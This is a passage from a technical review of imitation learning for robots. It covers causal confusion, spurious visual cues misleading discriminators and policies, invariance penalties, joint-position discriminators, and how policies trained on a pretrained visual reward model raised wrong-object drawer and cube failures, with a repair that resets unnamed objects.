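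Actions show what the agent can influence, which can differ from what matters for the task. In *Distractor-Robust Reinforcement Learning via Variational Bisimulation*, Freed, Singh and colleagues (2026) give the example of an arm that has to reach a randomly placed target. The arm's actions never move the target, so a representation built around the effects of actions may omit it, even though the reward depends on it.

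Their method, VIBES, uses the reward as the signal. It draws on bisimulation, which treats two situations as equivalent if every action leads to the same rewards and to equivalent next situations with the same probabilities. Leaves moving on a tree don't affect a driver's rewards or the positions of other cars, so scenes that differ only in the leaves are equivalent. VIBES trains a network to predict the reward and the next latent vector from the current one, without reconstructing the image. A second network predicts the next latent vector from the full history of images and actions. The first network is penalised if it does worse than the second, because that would mean the current vector had lost useful information. A limit on how much information the vector can hold pushes it to discard information, which the prediction objective doesn't force it to do.

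On six tasks with moving background videos, changing body colours and a moving camera, VIBES averaged 701, compared with 599 for the best earlier method and 277 for DreamerV3, which learns by reconstructing images. On the reaching task, VIBES scored 930 and the best earlier method 598. Freed and colleagues say this gap arises because their vector has to contain the target's position to predict the reward. A version without the second network scored 925 on this task, so that network can't be the reason for the gap.

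Event images, actions and rewards can disagree about the same moving object:

| Moving object | Event images | Actions as the signal | Reward as the signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot's own arm | Keep | Keep | Keep |
| Target on a conveyor belt | Keep | Discard until the arm touches it | Keep |
| Loose ball that the arm may knock but the task ignores | Keep | Keep | Discard |
| Person walking past in the distance | Keep | Discard | Discard |

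The reward gives the right answer in every row, but VIBES used the true reward, which adversarial imitation doesn't have. A discriminator's reward can't replace it, because a representation trained to predict that reward has to keep any background that raises the discriminator's reward. The same circularity can affect Reed and colleagues' critic features. C-LAIfO's encoder is exposed to it through its critic, and only the random alterations counteract it.

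Using the agent's own actions avoids this circularity, because a robot can record its commands regardless of what the discriminator has learned. A network could use those commands to learn which parts of the agent's images respond to them, even if the expert's videos contain no actions. The network would still tend to omit the target on the conveyor belt, and it would have to work on expert images with backgrounds it had not seen in training.

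## Causal confusion in policies and in discriminators

Behaviour cloning trains no discriminator, and in the lifting experiments with TRAIL it coped with both the darkened gripper and the extra blocks. But a cloned policy can still rely on something that accompanies the expert's choices without causing them. De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019) describe this problem, called causal confusion, in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*.

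### A driver that waits for the brake light

"Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning" gives the example of a neural network that learns to drive by copying a person. Its camera shows the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. Because the light predicts braking so well, the network learns to brake only when the light is on. When the network drives, the light stays off until it brakes, so it never starts braking. If the designer covers the dashboard in the training images, the network learns to respond to pedestrians and drives well.

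A test on unseen recordings would not reveal the problem. Suppose a recording has 1,000 frames with five stops of 20 frames each, and the light in each frame shows whether the driver was braking one frame earlier. The rule "brake if the light is on" is wrong only in the first frame of each stop and the first frame after it, so it predicts the driver's action correctly in 99% of frames. In the car, the same rule would never brake, because the light comes on only after the car has started braking.

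*Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal* (2024) describes the error as predicting a cause, braking, from its effect, the light. Behaviour cloning learns $p(a\mid s)$, how often the expert takes action $a$ when observation $s$ occurs. A driver needs $p(a\mid do(s))$, how often the expert would take that action if someone set the observation to $s$. Switching the light on by hand would not make a person brake, so the light does not affect $p(a\mid do(s))$.

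The driver is hypothetical, but de Haan and colleagues produced the same failure in five simulated tasks: a car climbing a hill (MountainCar), a one-legged hopper, and the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. They gave the policy the previous action, as an extra number in the first two tasks and as a small digit on the screen in the games. Policies with and without this information predicted held-out expert actions almost perfectly, but when they acted, those with it needed many more demonstrations to do as well, or failed completely. In Pong, adding the digit lowered both the prediction error and the score.

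They also point to earlier driving-simulator results comparing a policy that received the car's recent path with one that did not. The policy with the path had lower error on held-out recordings (0.834 against 0.989), but it covered about half the distance and had nearly twice as many collisions. The difficulty persists in robotics. According to *BPP* (2026), most of the best robot policies act on the current observation alone because adding past observations often makes them worse.

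### One policy for every possible set of causes

The remedy that de Haan and colleagues propose is to train a policy that can work with any subset of its inputs, then find out which subset is right. If an observation has $n$ separate features, a list $G$ of $n$ zeros and ones states which of them the expert's action depends on. The policy is a single network

$$\pi_G(X)=f\bigl([X\odot G,\;G]\bigr),$$

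where $X\odot G$ multiplies each feature by its entry in $G$ and so sets the excluded features to zero. The network also receives $G$ itself, which lets it distinguish an excluded feature from one whose value happens to be zero. Each training example comes with a random $G$, and the network learns to predict the expert's action from whatever features remain.

The demonstrations cannot show which list is right, because a policy that uses the brake light fits them very well. De Haan and colleagues therefore tried two outside sources of evidence.

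- **Expert queries.** A mixture of the policies acts in the environment. The algorithm picks out the situations in which policies with different lists disagree most, and the expert states what they would do there. Each list gets a score for how well its policy predicts the answers.
- **Trial runs.** The algorithm draws a list, lets its policy act for one episode and records the total reward. This needs a reward, which imitation is supposed to do without, but only one number per episode.

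Thirty features allow over a billion lists, so the algorithm cannot try them all and fits each list's score as a sum of weights, one for each included feature. Suppose trial runs give a total reward of 10 with the road alone, 2 with the road and the light, 0 with the light alone and 1 with neither. The fitted weights are +5.5 for the road and −4.5 for the light, so the best list includes the road and excludes the light. After each run, the algorithm refits the weights and, in the next draw, favours lists with higher predicted scores.

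Using trial runs, the method found the true causes on MountainCar and the hopper. After tens of episodes, it came close to a policy that had never received the previous action. For the games, another network first compressed each screen into 30 or 50 numbers, which reduced performance somewhat. In Pong and UpNDown, the method still matched a policy trained on compressed screens without the digit, and it improved clearly in Enduro.

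Querying the expert helped on MountainCar and the hopper, with far fewer queries than DAgger, which needed hundreds on MountainCar and tens of thousands on the hopper. It did not help in the games. De Haan and colleagues suggest that agreement with the expert is an imperfect substitute for reward.

The method depends on separate features. When the researchers mixed MountainCar's three inputs so that each contained part of the previous action, the score fell from −137 to −145 with trial runs and from −140 to −165 with expert queries. Images do not come as separate features, and a compression network may not produce them.

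Later methods use evidence that is easier to collect. In *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023) change only the starting state, which an experimenter can usually set. They keep a feature if some part of the starting state is statistically related both to that feature and to the expert's actions soon afterwards, and hide it otherwise. They prove that, under their assumptions, this never hides a feature the expert uses. They tested the method on two simple control tasks.

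*GABRIL* (Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues, 2025) records where the expert looks and trains the policy's image network to respond most strongly there. Its gain over behaviour cloning was 179% larger than the next best method's on Atari games and 76% larger in simulated driving. The method assumes that irrelevant things do not draw the expert's gaze, though the researchers concede that people do get distracted.

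A third approach uses no evidence about causes. *Object-Aware Regularization for Addressing Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2021) introduced OREO, which hides whole objects at random during training to keep the policy from depending on any single one. On 27 Atari games with the previous action shown on the screen, OREO raised the average score from 73% to 106% of human level. Pfrommer and colleagues object that this reduces a policy's reliance on an irrelevant object but does not eliminate that reliance.

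### Robot policies that follow the camera instead of the instruction

Large robot policies trained on varied data still have this problem. In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) studied policies trained on Open X-Embodiment, a collection of over a million robot episodes from many projects. In simulation, they instructed three of these policies to put a spoon on a towel. All three consistently picked up a Coke can instead, a task that occurs only in a different part of the collection.

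They then reproduced the effect on a real robot arm with π0, a large pretrained policy that follows written instructions. In the extra training data, each of two cameras always appeared with its own object and instruction. They swapped these pairings for the test. The "shortcut degree" is a human rating of how far the policy performs the task paired with the camera in training instead of the one in the instruction.

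| Extra training data for π0 | Shortcut degree | Success with swapped pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Two camera–task pairs | 0.60 | 20% |
| The same, with a third object filmed by both cameras | 0 | 75% |
| The same pairs, with synthetic images from the other camera's position | 0.15 | 55% |

Their mathematical analysis explains why more data of the same kind would help less. Suppose a dataset has two equal parts that share no tasks and no viewpoints, and within each part tasks and viewpoints vary independently. The mutual information between task and viewpoint, scaled to run from 0 to 1, is then

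$$\frac{4}{C+4},$$

where $C$ adds up the entropies, in bits, of the tasks and viewpoints within each part. With one task and one viewpoint per part, $C=0$ and the viewpoint identifies the task completely. With two equally common tasks and two viewpoints per part, $C=4$ and the figure is 0.5. With eight of each, it is still 0.25, because the viewpoint always reveals which half of the tasks to expect. A task that appears in both parts breaks this link, as the third object did. Variety can also backfire. When Xing and colleagues increased the number of viewpoints from 2 to 10 but gave every task its own, the success of a smaller policy on unfamiliar pairs fell to zero.

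Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead*. They trained a policy on two groups of simulated tasks, one filmed from the left and the other from the right. When they swapped the sides, the policy never completed the task in the instruction, and its shortcut degree was 0.73. Their method, DILL, trains the policy to predict features of future frames that stay the same when the viewpoint or appearance changes. With DILL, the policy reached 58% success and a shortcut degree of 0.05.

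They also report success rates, in per cent, on a benchmark that alters the scene after training.

| Policy | Unaltered | Camera moved | Lighting changed | Background changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5 | 0.8 | 8.1 | 34.8 |
| UniVLA | 95.5 | 1.8 | 69.0 | 81.0 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 95.3 | 10.4 | 76.8 | 93.6 |
| DILL | 81.6 | 68.4 | 69.4 | 70.0 |

DILL's advantage is largest with the moved camera. It also did best when the benchmark added noise to the images, with 68.7% against 49.9% for OpenVLA-OFT, but OpenVLA-OFT did better under the lighting and background changes. These drops are weaker evidence of causal confusion than the swapped pairs. A policy may fail from a new angle because it has never acted from there, but a policy that carries out the wrong task from a familiar angle must be using the angle to choose the task. The same caution applies to a result in *Improving Generalization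 Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion* (2025), where a two-armed robot became drastically worse at passing a cube between its hands after a mild change in its surroundings.

### How the two mistakes differ

Like a discriminator that relies on a lamp, a causally confused policy predicts accurately from its cue, because the brake light and braking occur together in the recordings. Problems arise when the robot uses this prediction of what the expert did to choose its own actions.

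| | Cloned policy | Discriminator |
|---|---|---|
| What it learns to predict | The expert's action | Whether a frame is the expert's or the agent's |
| Training data | The expert's observations and actions | The expert's and the agent's observations |
| What it mistakes | What caused the action | What marks a frame as expert |
| Typical cue | Brake light, previous action, camera angle tied to a task | Gripper colour, lighting, memorised layout |
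| Data that would correct it | The expert's action after the cue changes, or rewards from trial runs | Expert behaviour with the agent's version of the cue, or failures with the expert's version |
| How the failure shows | Accurate on held-out recordings, poor when it acts | Accurate at telling the sources apart, while its reward hardly responds to progress |

A cue that misleads a policy may not mislead a discriminator, and vice versa. A cue can mislead a policy only if it varies with the expert's actions within the demonstrations, whereas it can mislead a discriminator only if it differs between the expert's data and the agent's. The dark gripper never varied, so it had no effect on behaviour cloning. A brake light that works the same way in the expert's and the agent's cars gives the discriminator no information beyond what the braking already shows.

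*CUPID* (2025) describes an experiment in which a policy and a classifier each relied on the wrong cue. The demonstrations showed two ways of taking a book from a shelf equally often, but the horizontal pull occurred mostly in front of a white background. Against white, the robot often pulled horizontally even when another book was stacked on top, causing that book to fall, and it succeeded in only 44% of trials. An earlier method, Demo-SCORE, finds bad demonstrations by training classifiers to tell failed states from successful ones. It appears to have linked failure to the stacked book, which was present in the failures, rather than to the white background that triggered the wrong choice. CUPID estimates how each demonstration affects the policy's results. Removing half of the demonstrations on that basis balanced the strategies across background colours and raised success to 84%.

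### Does acting in the environment cure a copied habit?

A GAIL agent acts throughout training, so it experiences the consequences of its habits. An agent that brakes only when the light is on will have collisions, which the expert's recordings don't contain. In *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022) argue that this gives methods that learn by acting, in which they include GAIL, an advantage over methods that learn only from recordings.

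Their example is a game with five levers, one of which is correct in each episode. The expert can see which one, but the learner gets only unreliable feedback after each pull. Suppose the expert pulls the correct lever 90% of the time and each wrong one 2.5% of the time, and the feedback is wrong 40% of the time. The learner pulls a lever at random and gets negative feedback.

A learner trained only on recordings treats its own pull as the expert's. The evidence for the chosen lever is then $0.9\times0.4=0.36$, and for each of the other four it is $0.025\times0.6=0.015$. Despite the feedback, the learner concludes that the lever it picked at random has an 86% probability of being correct. A learner trained by acting leaves out the first factor, because its own guess contains no information about which lever is correct. The evidence is 0.4 for the chosen lever and 0.6 for each of the others,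 so the chosen lever has a 14% probability of being correct.

In simulations, the learner trained only on recordings kept pulling its first lever in some versions of the game, and was still right one time in five after 2,000 pulls. The learner that allowed for its own actions matched the expert in every version where the feedback contained any information. Swamy and colleagues prove a general result of this kind for tasks in which the history eventually reveals what the expert knew and the learner can recover from early mistakes.

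The game leaves out the discriminator. Both learners use the expert's exact policy in their calculations, so no spurious feature can affect their comparison with the expert. In GAIL, the collision affects training only if it lowers the discriminator's score. Suppose that, with a pedestrian ahead, the expert brakes in 95% of frames and the agent in 5%. An ideal discriminator with no other cue gives braking a reward $-\log(1-D)$ that is 2.94 higher than driving on. If the agent's background also appears in only 1% of the expert's frames, the difference shrinks to 0.17, so the agent loses little reward by hitting the pedestrian.

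The experiments fit this division. De Haan and colleagues trained GAIL on the hopper with and without the previous action, found no significant difference, and concluded that causal confusion "is not an issue with GAIL". The hopper's discriminator received a short list of exact measurements, so little besides behaviour could separate the expert from the agent. GAIL also needed about 1,500 episodes, while their own method needed tens. On the Atari screens, GAIL never did better than chance.

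The OREO experiments had the same outcome on six games with the previous action shown as a digit on the screen. GAIL scored almost zero in most of them after 20 million steps. These failures don't show that GAIL's policy copied the previous action, since GAIL had often failed on images without the added digit, and neither team examined what its discriminator relied on. But they do mean that the evidence for a cure comes from a task without images.

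### An invariance penalty for the discriminator

Ovinnikov and Buhmann try to make the discriminator itself more reliable, with the penalty mentioned earlier that favours cues whose relation to the expert label stays the same across different sources of data. It comes from invariant risk minimisation, a way of training classifiers on data from several settings. The practical version, IRMv1, adds a penalty to the ordinary classification loss $L_e$ for each setting $e$:

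$$L_e(D)+\lambda\left(\frac{\partial}{\partial w}\,L_e(w\cdot D)\Big|_{w=1}\right)^{2}.$$

The number $w$ multiplies the network's raw output, so changing it makes every prediction more or less confident. If the derivative is zero in a given setting, neither change would lower the loss, so the network's confidence is right for that setting. The penalty therefore favours a network whose confidence is right in every setting.

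With a single yes-or-no cue, the derivative is $z(q-p)$, where $p$ is the share of frames in which the cue agrees with the label, $q$ is the network's confidence in the cue, and $z=\log\frac{q}{1-q}$. Suppose one cue agrees with the label in 80% of frames in each of two settings, and another agrees in 90% of frames in one setting and 70% in the other. The cues are equally accurate over all the data, so the ordinary loss favours a confidence of 0.8 in either. At that confidence, the steady cue has no penalty. The unsteady cue has derivatives of −0.14 and +0.14, and with $\lambda=50$, the value in the walking-robot tests below, its penalty is 0.96 in each setting. Using the unsteady cue lowers the ordinary loss by only 0.19, so the network does better to ignore it almost entirely.

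The penalty has to be calculated separately for each setting. Pooling the settings makes −0.14 and +0.14 cancel, so the penalty vanishes. This agrees with Lin and colleagues' theorem that stable features cannot be identified from pooled data. Ovinnikov and Buhmann write the loss separately for each setting, but they also say that their method doesn't require the settings to be specified explicitly, so it is unclear how well their batches separated the settings.

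The variety can come from several experts or from a replay memory of the agent's earlier behaviour. With a replay memory, the penalty could favour the wrong cue when images contain one the agent cannot control. In the first section's worked example, holding the block agrees with the expert label in 80% of frames early in training and in 50% once the agent has caught up, while the background agrees in 99.5% at both stages. Because the penalty favours stable cues, it would push the discriminator towards the background.

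#### The navigation test

In the first experiment, a point had to move to a target on a plane. Each expert passed through a different intermediate goal, to simulate demonstrations from several sources. Ovinnikov and Buhmann tried four strengths of the penalty and four numbers of discriminator updates per round, with both GAIL and its log-ratio variant AIRL. They describe a "consistent positive effect", but the penalised discriminator did better than the unpenalised one in only 16 of the 32 comparisons. With GAIL and two updates per round, the unpenalised version beat all four penalised ones and scored slightly above the expert.

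The penalty wins seven of the eight comparisons when the best of its four strengths is picked each time. But even if the penalty had no effect, the best of four attempts would beat a single attempt in about 6.4 of the eight on average.

#### Walking robots

The second experiment used simulated walking robots, ten expert recordings and a gradient penalty, a common regulariser that limits how sharply the discriminator's output changes with its input. The table gives GAIL's average scores with two reinforcement learning algorithms, SAC, which has a replay memory, and PPO, which learns only from the agent's latest behaviour.

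| Task (expert's score) | Algorithm | Plain | Gradient penalty | Invariance penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant (4,304) | SAC | 2,163 | 3,292 | 4,291 |
| Half-cheetah (9,019) | SAC | 942 | 1,983 | 2,353 |
| Hopper (1,710) | SAC | 3,080 | 2,819 | 3,316 |
| Walker (3,985) | SAC | 3,129 | 3,076 | 3,705 |
| Ant (4,304) | PPO | 18 | −28 | 26 |
| Half-cheetah (9,019) | PPO | 2,577 | 4,118 | 2,788 |
| Hopper (1,710) | PPO | 2,860 | 2,709 | 3,174 |
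| Walker (3,985) | PPO | 2,649 | 1,946 | 3,444 |

This is better evidence than the navigation test. The invariance penalty ranked first on all four tasks with both SAC and AIRL. But the results vary widely. For the ant with SAC, the standard deviations are 1,835, 1,366 and 1,243, all larger than the gap of 999 between the two penalties. On the hopper, every version scored far above the expert, so the score does not measure imitation well.

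Ovinnikov and Buhmann claim that the replay memory supplies the necessary variety, and they cite the larger gains with SAC as support. But the penalty also helped the hopper and the walker under PPO, which has no replay memory. Some of the benefit may come from ordinary regularisation, since any penalty on an overconfident discriminator can help.

Both experiments gave the discriminator numerical states, and the researchers leave images to future work. In *Invariant Causal Imitation Learning for Generalizable Policies*, Bica, Jarrett and van der Schaar (2021) added the penalty to several methods that learn policies from fixed recordings, and report that in general this was "not good enough". They explain that the penalty ignores how each action affects what the agent observes later.

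### Cues that never vary

All these remedies need data in which the cue does not always predict the expert's behaviour. *CIVIL* (Dai, Ramirez Sanchez and colleagues, 2025) illustrates what happens without such data, using a robot that learns to pick up a cup. If a bowl always stands 10 cm to the left of the cup in the demonstrations, the robot could learn to reach for the cup, for the point 10 cm to the right of the bowl, or halfway between those two points. All three rules fit every demonstration perfectly. If someone then moves the bowl 30 cm, the bowl rule misses the cup by 30 cm and the halfway rule misses it by 15 cm.

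For a linear policy the argument is short. Let $W^*$ be the expert's weights and let the rows of $Z$ be the robot's inputs in the demonstrations, so that the expert's actions are $ZW^*$. If some $V\neq0$ satisfies $ZV=0$, then

$$Z(W^*+V)=ZW^*,$$

and infinitely many sets of weights reproduce the expert's actions exactly. More demonstrations with the bowl in its usual place leave $ZV=0$ and so exclude none of them. Dai and colleagues state the result for correlated inputs in general, but it strictly requires an exact relation. If the bowl stood somewhere else in even a few demonstrations, only the cup rule would fit them all, though with noisy actions a few exceptions would be weak evidence. Their own solution is to have the teacher mark the relevant objects with stickers that the camera can track and name them aloud. Attaching the stickers took users less than 15 seconds in a coffee-making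 task.

Statistical tests on the recordings do not solve the problem. De Haan and colleagues measured how much information each MountainCar input carries about the expert's action. The two true causes, position and velocity, carried 0.38 and 0.71 bits, and the irrelevant previous action carried 0.65. A standard algorithm for finding causes would then hold the previous state and action fixed. This reduced all three figures to below 0.03 bits, so the algorithm would conclude that the expert responds to none of the three inputs. The previous step almost fully determines position and velocity, so they add almost no information.

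Recovering the expert's policy is harder still when the recordings omit some causes of the expert's actions. In *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding*, Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska (2025) consider both unrecorded information that the expert responds to and noise in the recorded actions that the expert does not know about. Without further assumptions, the expert's policy generally cannot be recovered from such data. If the noise adds to the action and becomes independent after a known number of steps, they can use older history to separate the expert's intentions from the noise. Even then, they can recover only the best policy based on the history, not the information that the expert alone had.

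When a cue never varies, acting in the environment can help correct a cloned policy but not a discriminator. Trial and error can correct a policy that reaches for the bowl instead of the cup, if it is rewarded for reaching the cup. An agent whose lamp is always off produces only more frames with the lamp off, and each one reinforces the discriminator's use of the lamp to identify the expert. As with the memorised block layouts, such data cannot show whether the lamp is part of the task. Constraining sets settle the question by assumption, and the alternative is to change the recordings. One successful demonstration with the lamp off would show that the task does not require the lamp, although a network might need many more before it stopped using it.

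## Rewards from joint positions and from pretrained visual models

A discriminator can be misled by a spurious visual feature, such as a lamp, only if that feature appears in its input. Two papers from October 2026 avoid training a discriminator on images, in different ways. In Trajectory-only Adversarial Distillation (TAD), Zhu and Wang keep the discriminator but give it only the robot's joint positions, while the policy still receives images. In *CRITICHACK*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) study policies that learn from a visual reward model that other researchers pretrained on a large collection of robot videos. Success rose in both cases, but the usual measures of a good reward were misleading.

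### A discriminator that receives eight numbers

The expert in TAD is another robot policy, which puts an object on a plate in 93.8% of simulated episodes. Agents usually learn from such an expert through on-policy distillation (OPD), which uses the probability the expert assigns to each of the agent's actions. A company that sells access to a robot policy may not provide those probabilities. TAD avoids this problem because it needs only recordings of the expert, collected once. The agent is OpenVLA-OFT, a policy with 7 billion parameters that receives camera images and a written instruction. It starts with a success rate of 26.2%.

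The policy chooses eight actions at a time, so an episode of 80 steps contains ten decisions. At each decision, a small discriminator receives eight joint positions, and the reward is the log-ratio $\log D-\log(1-D)$ from the first section. TAD adds up an episode's rewards to get a return $R_i$ and compares it with the returns of other episodes of the same task:

$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\bar R}{\text{standard deviation of the group}+10^{-6}}.$$

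The update raises the probability of every action in an above-average episode and lowers it for every action in a below-average one. A limit on how much the probabilities can change at once keeps the update stable.

Subtracting the average cancels anything that lowers all the returns equally. In the first section's worked example, the mismatched background added −4.61 to every log-ratio, which would lower each return here by 46.1 and leave $A_i$ unchanged. Dividing by the standard deviation enlarges differences that have become small, but it also enlarges noise. Returns of 2, 4, 4 and 6 give −1.22, 0, 0 and 1.22, and so do returns of 0.02, 0.04, 0.04 and 0.06. The policy therefore takes full-sized steps even if the discriminator's scores carry no information about the task.

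### Accurate discriminators and policies that did not improve

Zhu and Wang tried several versions before one worked. The table gives success over 256 test episodes.

| Signal | Discriminator's accuracy | Policy's learning rate | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| States and actions | 0.998 | at most 0.00001 | 25.4% |
| States and actions, weaker discriminator | 0.7–0.8 | at most 0.00001 | about 26% |
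| Joint positions | about 0.78 | 0.000002 | 26.2% |
| Joint positions | not reported | 0.00005 | 68.8% |
| The same, later with four passes over each batch | not reported | 0.00005 | 76.6% |
| OPD | none | 0.000002 | 28.1% |
| OPD | none | 0.00005 | 81.6% |

In the first row, the discriminator could tell the expert from the agent almost perfectly, yet the agent succeeded in 65 episodes, two fewer than before training. The actions may have given the discriminator an easy cue, but the table doesn't support blaming them for this failure or crediting joint positions with the later success. Joint positions did no better at the low learning rate, and neither did OPD, whose signal came directly from the expert. The version that reached 68.8% used the same discriminator recipe as the one that stayed at 26.2%, but with a learning rate 25 times higher. Nobody tried the state-action discriminator at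 that rate. The higher learning rate is only the likeliest explanation for the success, because the runs also differed in length and in when Zhu and Wang tested them.

A discriminator that receives actions can work. *Adversarial Dual On-Policy Distillation from Expressive Teacher* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used one on six simulated navigation, manipulation and walking tasks and beat strong baselines. The method combined the discriminator's reward with a target action for each situation the agent reached, and the combination did better than either signal alone.

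Zhu and Wang also trained a policy on random numbers instead of rewards. Its success during training peaked at 42%, well above the starting rate. They never tested this policy separately, and training differs from testing because the policy samples its actions instead of taking the most probable ones. Training success also fluctuates widely. In the second half of one TAD run it ranged from 41.8% to 77.0%, so the peak of such a curve is poor evidence that a reward works. Like the hopper that did respectably with a discriminator fixed at 0.5, the random-number policy is a control without any learned signal, and such controls show how much of a result needs no imitation.

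TAD finished at 76.6% against OPD's 81.6%, a difference of 13 episodes in 256, with one training run for each method. TAD needs less access to the expert than OPD, but it took five times as many practice episodes and 12.5 times as many optimisation passes through the data to get that close.

### What joint positions leave out

TAD's reward can't depend directly on lighting, gripper colour or memorised block layouts, but it also can't depend directly on the position of the object or the plate, which an object-centred discriminator would receive. The scenes vary at random, so the expert's recordings contain reaches to many places. An agent that reaches smoothly for an empty spot may pass through joint positions that are common in those recordings, and the discriminator would score them well. The eight numbers probably include the positions of the gripper's two fingers. If the fingers stop before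 closing, their positions indicate that something is between them, but not what it is or where it ends up.

In one test episode, the agent put the object on the plate, then picked it up again and took it away. Other methods had similar trouble, so the cause may not be that the reward leaves out objects. The share of episodes that succeeded at some point but not at the end was 18.0% for TAD, 22.2% for OPD and 16.5% for the expert.

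TAD's expert and agent also share a robot body, so the agent can in principle reproduce every joint position in the recordings. *Experience-Based Feasibility-Aware Generative Adversarial Imitation from Observation under Embodiment Mismatch* (Takebayashi, Perantoni and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when the agent can't reproduce the demonstrations. A simulated point had to travel 8 metres to a goal, and the discriminator received only pairs of successive positions. Half of the 20 demonstrations stayed within the point's speed limit and half exceeded it. An episode ended if the point exceeded the limit. Ordinary adversarial imitation reached the goal in 15% of trials.

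Their remedy is to train a second network to reconstruct the agent's own movements. A demonstrated step that this network reconstructs badly is unlike anything the agent has done, so it gets less weight when the discriminator is trained. The weights increase as the agent gains experience. This raised the success rate to 90%, averaged over 20 training runs. The experiment used no images, yet the discriminator could still tell expert from agent by a difference in speed that the agent could not imitate.

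### A reward model that never compares expert with agent

*Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) trained a general reward model by adapting a vision-language model with 4 billion parameters to more than a million recordings, from 21 kinds of robot and from people. Given a video and an instruction, the model estimates the task's progress at each frame and the probability that the robot has succeeded. The training guards against some of the shortcuts described in earlier sections. When the model learns which of two recordings is better, both have eight frames, so it can't use length to choose between them. Some training pairs combine recordings of two different tasks, and the one that doesn't match the instruction counts as zero progress.

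Luo and colleagues used Robometer without further training, so no part of their method learns to distinguish expert frames from agent frames. In simulation, a robot arm had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer was already partly open. The starting policy had learned from demonstrations, and reinforcement learning then adjusted it over 40 rounds of 126 episodes, with Robometer's final success probability as the reward. For a control group, the reward was the simulator's measure of how far the middle drawer had opened.

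The outcomes came from the simulator's record of the drawers, which Robometer never received. An episode was a success if the middle drawer ended at least 54 mm open, and a wrong-object failure if it did not and the upper drawer opened more than 20 mm further. Before reinforcement learning, 17.2% of 512 test episodes were successes and 14.1% were wrong-object failures.

| Reward | Change in success (points) | Change in wrong-object failures (points) |
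|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward-8B, another pretrained model | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Simulator's measure | +13.9 | +1.6 |

The uncertainty is about 3 to 5 points either way, but the pattern held in every run. Counting a later repetition, wrong-object failures rose by at least 7.4 points in all eight runs with Robometer and by at most 4.1 points in all eight with the simulator's measure.

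### Why both outcomes rise together

Judging by the success rate alone, the training seemed to work. The reward model also did well on the usual test, scoring a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure 85% of the time on the starting policy's episodes. But in 83% of the failures, the robot opened neither drawer far enough to count, and these failures are easy to recognise. Against wrong-object failures alone, a success scored higher only 54% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance.

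The mathematics of cautious optimisation shows why this is enough to cause harm. Suppose training maximises the average reward minus $\beta$ times the policy's divergence from its starting point. The best policy then produces each episode $\tau$ with probability

$$p(\tau)\propto p_0(\tau)\,e^{r(\tau)/\beta},$$

where $p_0$ is its probability under the starting policy and $r$ its reward. When $\beta$ is large, an outcome becomes more common exactly when its average reward is above the average over all episodes. It doesn't have to beat success.

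On the drawer task, successes scored 0.64 on average, wrong-object failures 0.61 and all episodes together 0.32, which implies about 0.18 for the other failures. If every episode had its group's average score, $\beta=0.5$ would multiply the shares of successes, wrong-object failures and other failures by 3.6, 3.4 and 1.4, before rescaling to 100%.

| Outcome | Before training | Average score | Predicted | After training |
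|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 17.2% | 0.64 | 29.7% | 27.4% |
| Wrong-object failure | 14.1% | 0.61 | 22.9% | 25.0% |
| Other failure | 68.8% | 0.18 | 47.4% | 47.6% |

This value of $\beta$ makes the last row fit, so the test is how the gain is split between the other two rows. Training turned low-scoring episodes into successes and wrong-object failures in nearly equal numbers. Luo and colleagues' own calculation, which uses each episode's actual score, predicts a rise of 9.7 points in success and 7.2 in wrong-object failures. The second figure is somewhat low, probably because fine-tuning can also create behaviour that the starting policy never showed.

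They then changed the instruction and scored the same videos again. For "pick up the cup", every group scored below 0.02, so Robometer responds to the kind of task. For "open the top drawer", episodes where the robot had opened the middle drawer scored 0.75, higher than the 0.60 for episodes where it had opened the top one. The score depends on whether a drawer opens and hardly at all on which drawer the instruction names. The mismatched pairs in Robometer's training may not have taught this distinction, because a model can reject most recordings of a different task without working out which of two similar objects the instruction means.

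#### Predictions made before training

Luo and colleagues tested the explanation on a second task, stacking a bright red cube on a wooden block while a decoy cube stood nearby. The starting policy chose a cube mainly by its position, so a wrong stack replaced a correct one and the relevant comparison was between those two scores. With a nearly red decoy, Robometer gave higher scores to stacks from one of the two positions, whichever cube stood there. The researchers predicted that training would favour the decoy only when it occupied that position. Wrong stacks rose from 20% to 69% when it did. As predicted, they fell from 18% to zero when the cubes swapped places, and also fell in a third arrangement with decoys of two colours.

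The same comparison can serve as a check before any training. Researchers can run the starting policy for a few hundred episodes, label the outcomes, and compare the average score of wrong-object failures with that of the episodes they could replace. The check was right in all nine studies, and in seven of them Luo and colleagues made the prediction in advance. It requires someone to think of the wrong outcome first, because a failure that nobody has named would remain among the "other" failures.

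### Putting the other objects back

The repair removes the reward for moving the wrong object. After each episode, the software resets the simulator to its recorded state at each of the eight frames that Robometer receives, returns every object that the instruction doesn't name to its starting place, and renders the frames again. If the robot wrongly opened the upper drawer, the new frames show its arm pulling at nothing. On the starting policy's episodes, this lowered the average score of wrong-object failures from 0.61 to 0.19, below the new overall average of 0.27, while the average score of successes fell only from 0.64 to 0.61.

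Training on these scores raised success by 14.1 points and wrong-object failures by 1.9, about the same as training on the simulator's measure. In the stacking arrangement that had gone wrong, success rose from 19% to 82% and wrong stacks disappeared. Rendering the frames again without moving anything back did not help, so the improvement came from moving the objects back. A simpler rule, which cancelled the reward whenever an unnamed object moved by more than 1 mm, failed badly. The robot had nudged another drawer in 85 of the starting policy's 88 successes, so the rule also penalized successful attempts.

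Luo and colleagues also ran the policies on a physical arm in front of a matching cabinet, with 120 trials for each row and no further training.

| Policy | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
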